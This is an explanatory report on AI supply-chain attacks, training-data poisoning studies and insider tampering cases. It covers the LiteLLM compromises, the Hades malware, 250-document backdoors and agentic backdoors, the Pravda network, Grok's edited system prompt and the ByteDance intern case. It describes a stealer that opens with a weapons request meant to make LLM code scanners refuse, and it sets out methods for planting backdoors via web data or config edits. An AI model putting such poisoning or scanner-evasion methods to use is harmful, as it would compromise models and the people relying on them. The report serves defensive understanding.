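The attacker changed the workflow so that it fetched source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. The extra hyphen, a typosquatter's trick, here disguised a change to a build file. LiteLLM's official source stayed clean, as it had in March. The attacker then used a third engineer's account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

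LiteLLM has since warned that its first updates contained mistakes and omissions, so some details of this sequence may be wrong. The company's later posts confirm the central point that its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious package. The valid signature correctly showed that the file came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

The stolen tokens probably came from an AI tool's logs. LiteLLM found an unexpected user account on an internet-facing server where it ran its own product. According to LiteLLM, the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that records responses also records the token. LiteLLM believes the intruder copied its engineers' tokens from the logs. It initially suspected that the intruder had got in through a recently patched vulnerability.

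The malware again ran whenever Python started. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that the attacker added three files to the folder where Python keeps installed packages, including a .pth file and sitecustomize.py, both of which Python loads automatically. Even running pip to check whether a machine had the bad version would start the malware. Several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of the package's publication, but it stayed on PyPI for another hour and a half, so users who hadn't heard about the attack could still install it.

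Besides the usual passwords and cloud keys, the stealer looked for login files from AI coding tools, including Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. Wiz, a cloud security company, saw the attacker begin testing stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after the theft. The attacker checked whether the keys gave access to Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which a thief runs models at the victim's expense or sells access to them.

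### Worms that hijack one package after another

TeamPCP took over LiteLLM with credentials from an earlier victim, and a worm can automate this. It steals publishing credentials from an infected developer's machine, uses them to release infected versions of that developer's packages, and spreads to whoever installs them. The first widely reported such worm, Shai-Hulud, infected more than 180 npm packages in September 2025.

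TeamPCP later used a version called Mini Shai-Hulud. In a post assuring its users that they were safe, LiteLLM says researchers at Aikido Security discovered the attack on 11 May 2026, and that it involved malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the library programs use to send requests to the French AI company Mistral. The malware ran when a program imported the library.

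The Hades wave followed in mid-2026, concentrated on PyPI, and combined hijacking with typosquatting. The security company Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages and reported 23 more package versions a day later, according to the news site SC Media. The genuine packages that Hades infected were bioinformatics tools: embiggen, ensmallen, gpsea, phenopacket-store-toolkit, ppkt2synergy and pyphetools. Most of the AI-themed packages were new look-alikes that the attackers had made, such as langchain-core-mcp, whose name borrows from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. Other fakes imitated ordinary Python packages with misspellings such as "rsquests".

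Hades used three delivery methods:

- A .pth file downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a stealer whenever Python started.
- Some packages hid the starting code in a compiled extension, a file of machine code that Python loads when a program imports the package. A scanner that reads only Python source files would miss it.
- langchain-core-mcp contained a .pth file that searched the machine for the stealer but didn't include the stealer itself. Socket suspects that the attackers planned to install the two parts separately, so that neither package would look complete on its own.

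The stealer began with a request for help producing biological and nuclear weapons, addressed to the language models that security companies increasingly use to examine suspicious code. The attackers apparently hoped that a model would refuse the request and stop analyzing the code. Socket's researchers think this could work against a system that sends every file straight to a language model. It doesn't affect ordinary detection tools, which look for known patterns or monitor what a program does. Defenders can also treat a refusal as a warning sign, since harmless packages rarely contain such requests.

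By then Socket had counted 473 malicious package files on npm and PyPI since 1 June that it connected to Mini Shai-Hulud.

### Criminal groups and state hackers

TeamPCP wanted money and attention. It stole credentials and extorted victims, and *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs on Security, 2026) describes its campaign as the longest-running spree of software supply-chain attacks ever. The group reached LiteLLM just five days after it altered Trivy, and it made little effort to stay hidden. It left taunts on victims' pages and held contests that rewarded hackers for compromising widely used packages. Researchers found that it had also deployed code to wipe machines in Iran, which is hard to explain as a way to make money.

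*Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, who calls the group "not especially sophisticated" and attributes its success to how quickly it used public exploits and other people's ideas. The group is probably nearer to OC3 on RAND's scale than to the state-backed levels above it. The Australian police nevertheless estimate that the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials.

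State groups can wait longer. RAND assumes they can spend a year or more on one operation, and they don't need the first week's thefts to cover their costs. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages. Security companies track the group under several names, including Sapphire Sleet and BlueNoroff. Unlike the boastful TeamPCP, the group quietly poisoned packages that developers already trusted and used generative AI to disguise the malware, according to Amazon. The two groups' motives may overlap more than their methods, because investigators have long connected BlueNoroff with thefts of money and cryptocurrency for the North Korean state.

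The evidence for who did what is uneven:

| Case | Suspected attacker | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | TeamPCP | Taunts, shared servers and malware, infiltration of the group | Strong for the group, untested in court for individuals |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | TeamPCP | Research and reporting on the group's attacks | Fairly strong |
| Hades, 2026 | TeamPCP or an imitator | Similar code and methods | Weak |
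| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unknown | No public identification | None |
| Package attacks that Amazon described in August 2026 | North Korean group | Amazon's own analysis | Plausible, but one company's judgement |

As evidence of who was behind the March attack, Boost Security cites the phrase "teampcp owns BerriAI", which the intruder left in a repository description and which matched taunts from the Trivy attack. A taunt is easy to fake, but the shared infrastructure and unusually direct evidence from Google support the attribution. 24 Канал's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди* reports that a Google analyst spent months winning a hacker's trust and gained access to a private chat with about 12 core members. Google passed its findings to the police.

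Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August over the TeamPCP supply-chain attacks. The authorities allege that the men were "principal participants" and received cryptocurrency for their roles (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The charges don't establish who uploaded which package.

Code similarities have become a poor guide to authorship since May 2026, when someone published the source code of a version of Shai-Hulud. Anyone could have adapted it for Hades. Sources also disagree about who wrote the original worm. Krebs on Security credits it to TeamPCP, but Eriksen says TeamPCP only cloned the worm and that there is no sign the group was behind the 2025 attacks.

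### Stolen secrets and unchanged models

No published account of these attacks describes a model that gave different answers as a result. Mini Shai-Hulud, Hades and both LiteLLM compromises stole credentials, and the Ultralytics malware mined cryptocurrency. The infected mistralai package was a library for contacting Mistral's models, so infecting it didn't alter their weights. Unit 42's test models carried code for remote access, which didn't require the researchers to change the models' answers.

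The attackers probably had little use for an altered model, but they often had enough access to make a model misbehave. A LiteLLM gateway handles every question and answer that passes between a company's applications and a model, so malicious code there could rewrite either one without changing the weights. The October malware included a component that checked every hour for new code to run, which would have let the attacker add such a function later. Someone who re-registers an abandoned model name can go further and replace the weights, the chat template or both.

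Investigators may also have missed changes of this kind. Stolen data has to leave the machine, and they can search for the connection to an unfamiliar address. A gateway that altered one answer in ten thousand would leave no such trace, and investigators could detect the change only if the company had kept the original answers to compare.

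## Outsiders who poison training data

An outsider who poisons training data can change a model's weights without logging in to the developer's systems. The attacker puts material in places that developers copy from, such as web pages, wikis, public code repositories and shared datasets. If a developer collects that material and trains on it, the developer's own training run makes the attacker's change to the weights. The attacker can't force this to happen and usually doesn't know which pages a developer will collect or which of them the filters will remove.

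For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an outsider to get poisoned data into a training set.

### Expired domains and timed wiki edits

The first method is to buy expired domains that an image dataset still links to. This kind of dataset contains only web addresses and captions, so its users download the images themselves, sometimes years later, and get whatever the domain's new owner serves.

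Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million images, for no more than $60 a year. That share is roughly 40,000 images. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. In six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

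To measure the effect on a model, the researchers swapped 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the attacker wanted. This attack would have cost more than $60, because the attacker can't change the captions and has to buy domains whose captions already suit the purpose. The researchers allowed $1,000 for those domains.

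The second method exploits the schedule of Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer later reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate ignores account bans and limits on rapid editing, which would lower the figure.

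The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The maintainers of six datasets have since published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image so that downloaders can reject altered ones. Hashes don't help with text newly collected from the web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

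### What 250 documents did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share. If the share is what matters, large models are safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

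The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, counting repeat runs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as much. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens. The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

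The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens in total. The poisoned share was therefore 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

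Gibberish can make a product useless on a chosen subject, but it is a weak payload because it can't steal anything or persuade anyone, and a user who sees it knows something is broken. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it right after pretraining, the first and largest round of training.

They also tried a subtler behaviour, in which a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned documents again mattered far more than their share of the training data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. In a third experiment, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later training on example conversations, so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered most there too. Developers usually keep fine-tuning data private, so a contractor might be able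 to plant such examples, but an outsider who can only publish text online could not.

The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, measured before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive that later training and whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

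### Backdoors that survive later training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. One of them, which makes the model output gibberish, still had an effect at 0.001%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a much more dangerous payload, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text containing 0.1% poison, then used clean data to train them as agents that type commands on a computer.

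They tested two triggers. One was an odd string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear naturally on that company's computers. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the fully trained agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
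|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The wording of the poison also mattered. The results in the table are for documents that stated the rule in plain prose, such as a note about a software fix. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's result fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

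But 0.1% of the data was around half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with only 2,500 poisoned documents, using the rare string as the trigger, and it issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. They ran this test once and didn't try the stronger file-path trigger with so few documents. Their work shows that a harmful backdoor can survive ordinary training, but not that 250 documents are enough to plant one.

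### Getting planted text past the filters

Both experiments put the poison directly into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted on other people's websites would end up in training data. They studied reader comments, which an attacker can post automatically on many sites.

They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and simulated the attack on saved copies:

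- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the main text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would succeed about 4% of the time and need around 6,300 attempts.

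These numbers probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. The simulation couldn't account for moderators or spam blocking, and other developers use different filters. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poisoned text than the 250 long documents that Souly and colleagues used. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, didn't work because the text that the crawler saved didn't include them.

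### Political influence: the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in a year. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

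The operators publish so many articles for so few readers that they seem to be writing for crawlers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls this practice "LLM grooming". Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, however, describes only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

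Estimates of the effect on chatbots differ widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a later academic audit that put 13 prompts to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Neither result shows that the network changed any weights, because many chatbots search the web while answering and may have found a Pravda page.

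*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at training data directly. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To find out whether such text reaches the weights, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a known article and checked whether it could continue word for word. They couldn't test Pravda articles this way because most of them are newer than the model's training data.

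The model reproduced, almost verbatim, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It had therefore memorized the text, but it wouldn't necessarily make the same claims when asked about the subject. The test found no trace in the model of nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News.

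DFRLab nevertheless expects Pravda's articles to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses", and cites the 250-document result in support. That result is a poor guide to Pravda's effect, because the gibberish trigger was a phrase the models had learned nothing else about, while a false claim about Ukraine competes with everything else in the training data about the war. Propaganda is more likely to work on subjects and in languages where there is little other text.

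### Artists and opponents of AI

Some artists poison their own work to protect it. Nightshade, a tool from academic researchers, makes small changes to an image so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong associations. It affects only developers who collect the altered images. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026).

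In laboratory tests, fewer than 100 images altered with Nightshade could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a prompt. Later researchers found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training, or simply enlarge the images first. Nightshade's downloads show that many artists wanted to try it, but they aren't evidence that it damaged any commercial model.

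Poison Fountain, which started around the beginning of 2026, has a more aggressive aim. Futurism describes it as an attempt to sabotage AI models by feeding bad data to companies' crawlers, and repeats a claim that its members work for major American AI companies. Even if they do, they are acting as outsiders, because the project doesn't use access from their jobs.

Website owners who join the project pass crawlers' requests to a service that generates fresh text and code containing deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of these documents by hand and found at least one error, such as reversed logic or an invented fact, in 68%. They also ran the code through the filters used for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, because they check a file's form but not whether its code is correct.

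However, StarCoder2's developers took their data from code repositories, so the poisoned code would reach such a model only if someone uploaded it to a repository. Another tool already uploads poisoned code this way. On the open web, Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, including some from a data-poisoning service. Only one page was in FineWeb, a published training dataset, and it came from Nepenthes, a tool that mainly wastes crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless series of generated pages.

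That falls far short of damaging a model. Assorted errors are also a less efficient poison than a backdoor, where every poisoned document trains the same behaviour. Carlini and colleagues point out that large models tolerate a lot of random noise in training data, but a tiny amount of carefully chosen poison can change a specific behaviour.

### Commercial promotion

Companies have reason to want chatbots to recommend their products, and a popular example shows how easily they might achieve this. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, this almost certainly wasn't training-data poisoning. Developers don't retrain their models overnight, so the chatbots must have found the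 page through a web search.

Paid publicity does get into weights, though. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 405B could recite phone numbers and addresses from announcements that public-relations firms distributed. The companies behind those announcements probably wanted ordinary publicity and weren't thinking about AI, whereas with Pravda there are signs of intent but no measured effect on weights.

Graf and colleagues tested whether promotional text can change a model's preferences. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short passages favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When the promotional passages made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model preferred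 the favoured brand in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations narrowed the gap to 54.0% against 51.3%.

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but the variety of the poisoned text may be one reason. Graf and colleagues drew theirs from 40 handwritten passages per pair of brands, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics. If so, an advertiser who posts the same slogan everywhere may gain little.

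### A slower attack with a more lasting result

An outsider who poisons training data doesn't need a password or any access to the developer's files. But the outsider has to wait for a developer to collect the poisoned page, keep it and train a new model on it, and may never find out whether any of this happened. Someone who can edit a chat template or a loader can change a model's behaviour the next time the software starts, and can check at once whether the change worked.

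If the attack does work, it is harder to undo than a malicious template, which an engineer can remove by restoring the clean file. The effect of poisoned data is spread through the weights, where backdoors are hard to find, and is present in every copy that users download. Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor weaken under further clean training, so DFRLab's claim that full retraining is the only remedy is probably too strong. Still, a developer would first have to suspect that the backdoor was there.

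## Insiders who change training code, checkpoints and settings

An insider can poison training data faster than an outsider because an engineer who prepares a training set can copy 250 poisoned files straight into its folder. Most of the text that outsiders plant on the web never reaches a training set.

An insider is anyone whose job or role gives them legitimate access to the pipeline they tamper with. Rank has little to do with it. An intern who can write to shared storage is an insider, and so is a contractor who labels data. Four kinds of access give the most power over a model:

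| Access | What its holder can change |
|---|---|
| Committing code | The training program, the loader and their configuration files |
| Writing to shared storage | Training data and checkpoints, often including colleagues' |
| Editing prompts | The standing instructions of a model already in use |
| Starting and stopping jobs | Which code and settings a run uses, and whether a colleague's run finishes |

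Insiders log in with valid credentials, so there is no break-in to detect. Strange locations, unfamiliar devices and repeated wrong passwords trigger login alarms, but an employee working at their own desk does not. Insiders also know which files their colleagues review closely. A company may require a second engineer to approve every change to its program code but let anyone adjust a settings file. Employees soon learn about this gap, which an outsider would have to discover.

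The insider's third advantage is having a plausible reason for almost any change. Researchers routinely adjust settings, restart jobs and overwrite checkpoints. An insider can alter the model without touching the code by overwriting the latest checkpoint before a crashed run resumes, so that training continues from the altered version. The storage system may record who wrote the file, but the same accounts write new checkpoints constantly, so the record may not look unusual. If the checkpoint is a pickle file, loading it can also run code.

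An intruder with stolen credentials gets only some of these advantages. The attacker who published the malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026 used three engineers' accounts, but couldn't have answered a colleague who asked what the change was for.

Insiders also run risks that a stranger with a free account doesn't. The logs contain their names, few other people could have made the same change, and the police know where to find them. Most known cases were discovered because someone was careless or the effect was hard to miss, so they are a poor guide to what a careful insider could do.

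### Sabotage, theft and fraud

The CERT Coordination Center, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected more than 850 insider cases. These include sabotage, in which insiders use their access to harm the organisation or someone in it; theft of information; and fraud, in which insiders misuse the organisation's data or systems for personal gain.

Discussions of insiders at AI companies usually focus on theft. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. In 2026 a judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording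 device in a conference room, which is alleged espionage rather than poisoning. A thief normally wants the original to keep working, because a fault might lead someone to investigate.

Poisoning usually resembles sabotage, but it doesn't fit that category exactly. An employee who makes a chatbot promote a political view wants to influence its users, and may not want to harm the company, take anything or make money.

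### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had wrecked AI training at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ByteDance confirmed part of the story, saying that the intern had disrupted the model training of a research project and that it had dismissed him in August. SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* describes an internal memo of 5 November in which the company alleged that the intern, Tian Keyu, had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared out resources.

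*The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes posts claiming that the ByteDance intern had injected code into a cluster of graphics processors, altered parameters and caused up to $10 million in damage. Some said he sat in meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing. ByteDance called the reported losses, and the involvement of 8,000 processors, "seriously exaggerated". It also said that its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected.

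The technical details are the least certain part. Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, repeats a rumour that Tian had used malware connected with Hugging Face. Other anonymous accounts described altered checkpoints and random delays in colleagues' jobs. These methods could work, and a random delay would be easy to mistake for a slow network. But ByteDance hasn't publicly confirmed that Tian used any of them.

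Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's machine-learning team struggled to find the source of the disruption. An unnamed industry insider told Lv's publication, Yicai, that the company lacked "permission isolation", which would limit each employee to the files and jobs they need.

ByteDance sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, call it unusual to sue an intern for that much. According to TechNode, ByteDance sued because Tian had repeatedly denied involvement.

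A court ruling against Tian became public in October 2026, when Bloomberg reported on his new company. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's account of the Bloomberg report, *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). If the ruling settles the original claim, ByteDance won about 6% of the damages it sought. ByteDance had sued for losses from a civil wrong, according to 智东西's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026). Breach of contract is a narrower finding, because an intern could break an employment contract without altering any code.

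Tian now admits to less than ByteDance alleged. He told Bloomberg he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He accepted that this was wrong but called it a "vigilante act". Tampering with the training code would be poisoning, but shutting down a program isn't, since it leaves every file unchanged. The published details of the ruling don't show which account the court believed. Neither account involves a model that learned to give different answers.

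雷峰网's *当年「字节投毒实习生」田柯宇，估值 2 亿美元，要挑战李飞飞做世界模型* still calls Tian the "poisoning intern" and says he single-handedly brought down a big company's computing cluster, which is far more than ByteDance has claimed.

### Grok's edited system prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation. An employee who can edit the system prompt can change the chatbot's answers without retraining the model.

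In February 2025, Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, but its answers later softened. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI admitted to a prompt change that shielded both men. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

The change in May was more conspicuous. xAI said someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, including a picture of a dog and a baseball player's performance. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour the same day.

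One edited text changed a public chatbot's behavior within hours. The edit needed no training run or computing power, and xAI could undo it just as quickly by restoring the old text. Because the edit didn't require changing Grok's weights, checking their hash would not have detected it.

VentureBeat reproduces xAI's explanation. The company said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised three remedies:

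- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change;
- to add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review;
- to set up a round-the-clock team to respond when automated systems missed a bad answer.

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a suspicious instruction, but only if xAI publishes the one it actually runs. The prompt is also only one way to steer a chatbot. The Decoder describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. xAI may have used other methods, such as further training. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those methods too.

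A prompt edit can also have effects its author didn't plan. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives", meant for answers about South Africa, may have affected answers on other subjects. The evidence for that instruction is weak, since it comes from Grok's description of its prompt.

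In VentureBeat's account, the phrase "rogue employee", often used to explain the May incident, comes from one of Grok's replies, not from xAI's statement. That reply is weak evidence, since a language model has no information about who edited its instructions unless someone gives it that information. xAI named nobody and didn't explain how the person bypassed the review. VentureBeat considers a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible.

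The content of the changes is another reason for doubt. The February change protected Musk from criticism, and the May change promoted a claim he had often repeated. Musk could have asked for both, or an employee could have made them to please him. The May change could also have come from someone who wanted to embarrass him. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. If Musk did approve either change, it was a company decision that xAI later disowned, not an insider attack in the usual sense.

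### The 89-terabyte deletion in Beijing

The clearest criminal case of an insider damaging AI models involves destruction rather than poisoning. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes the case of Wang, an engineer in the short-drama department of a Beijing technology company. In July and August 2024, the department told its staff three times to move their files from one group of servers to another, and warned that they would then no longer be allowed to use the old group. Wang confirmed that he had read the messages.

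On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his old account, which still worked. He found none of his department's files there and tried to list those of the AI games department, but the system was slow to respond. He then used the highest administrator rights to force-delete everything in the directory, and went home. Maintenance staff stopped the command 17 hours later. By then it had erased 89 terabytes, including training data and the company's own models for generating 3D objects and rendering images.

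Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages in which he agreed to let an acquaintance secretly use the company's computing power, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. More than a month after the deletion, Wang wrote to the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. In March 2026 a court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, or about $30,000. 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026) reports that he lost his appeal on 26 June.

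The deletion left no altered model for the company to use or release by mistake. The company was also certain to notice the missing model because work would stop without it, whereas a poisoned model can keep working for months.

But a poisoner could have used the same weaknesses as Wang. The company had announced that it would withdraw access but had not done so, and an engineer in one department could act as an administrator over another department's files. With the same rights, Wang could have edited the training data instead of erasing it.

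### A misplaced decimal point

The command Wang typed couldn't show whether he had acted deliberately, and prosecutors relied on his messages. The same problem arises with changes to training settings, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on a million example conversations. Of these, 900,000 cover general subjects, 90,000 cover programming, and 10,000 show an assistant refusing dangerous requests. Because there are so few refusals, the company sets the training program to use each one five times. The configuration file has one line for each group of examples, with the number 1 for general subjects and for programming, and 5 for refusals.

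An engineer changes the 5 to 0.5. The program now uses only half of the refusals, once each. This cuts their share of the training examples from 4.8% (50,000 of 1,040,000) to 0.5% (5,000 of 995,000).

The run finishes on time, and the model's scores in mathematics and programming barely change. The release team hashes and signs the weights, and the hash and signature are valid because the file is exactly what the training run produced. The model may comply with more dangerous requests, though it's hard to predict how many more, since a model can learn a good deal from 5,000 examples. A company that tests refusals before each release might catch the difference. It could also have the program print how many examples it used from each group and compare the totals with the plan.

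If a colleague finds the line later, the engineer can say that the decimal point was a slip, that the value was left over from a quick trial, or that they thought the number was a fraction of the data. Someone who had made an honest mistake would say the same things, and the change history shows who edited the line and when, but not why.

An insider who lowers a number and passes it off as a typing error can weaken a behaviour in general, but can't make the model obey a secret phrase this way. To plant that kind of backdoor, the insider would have to add examples that contain the phrase, and 250 such files can't be explained as a typing error. The changes that are easiest to explain away are therefore probably imprecise, while a precise backdoor leaves better evidence for anyone who reads the data.

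### Motives on record and motives in theory

Grievance and private gain have real cases behind them. The evidence for the other motives is much thinner.

| Motive | Closest case | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | ByteDance, 2024 | Documented: both sides describe a conflict over computing resources, though they disagree about what Tian did |
| Private gain | Beijing deletion, 2024 | Documented in a criminal judgment, but for destruction |
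| Ideology | Grok, May 2025 | Suspected; nobody has publicly identified the person or the motive |
| Work for a state or rival | Google trade secrets | Theft proven, service to a state not proven |
| Lasting control over a model | None | Argued for |

Ideology is a plausible motive at companies whose staff disagree about whether to build the technology. The closest thing to an organised effort is Poison Fountain, but its members act as outsiders even if some work for AI companies.

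The case against Ding shows how hard it is to prove that an insider works for a state. He had started a company in China and applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft. The judge overturned the espionage conviction in August 2026 because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period charged, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding also copied files but didn't alter them. A state that wants to catch up can use stolen designs. It would have more reason to poison a model if it expected a rival's army or government to rely on that model, but no public case shows an agent inside an AI company doing that.

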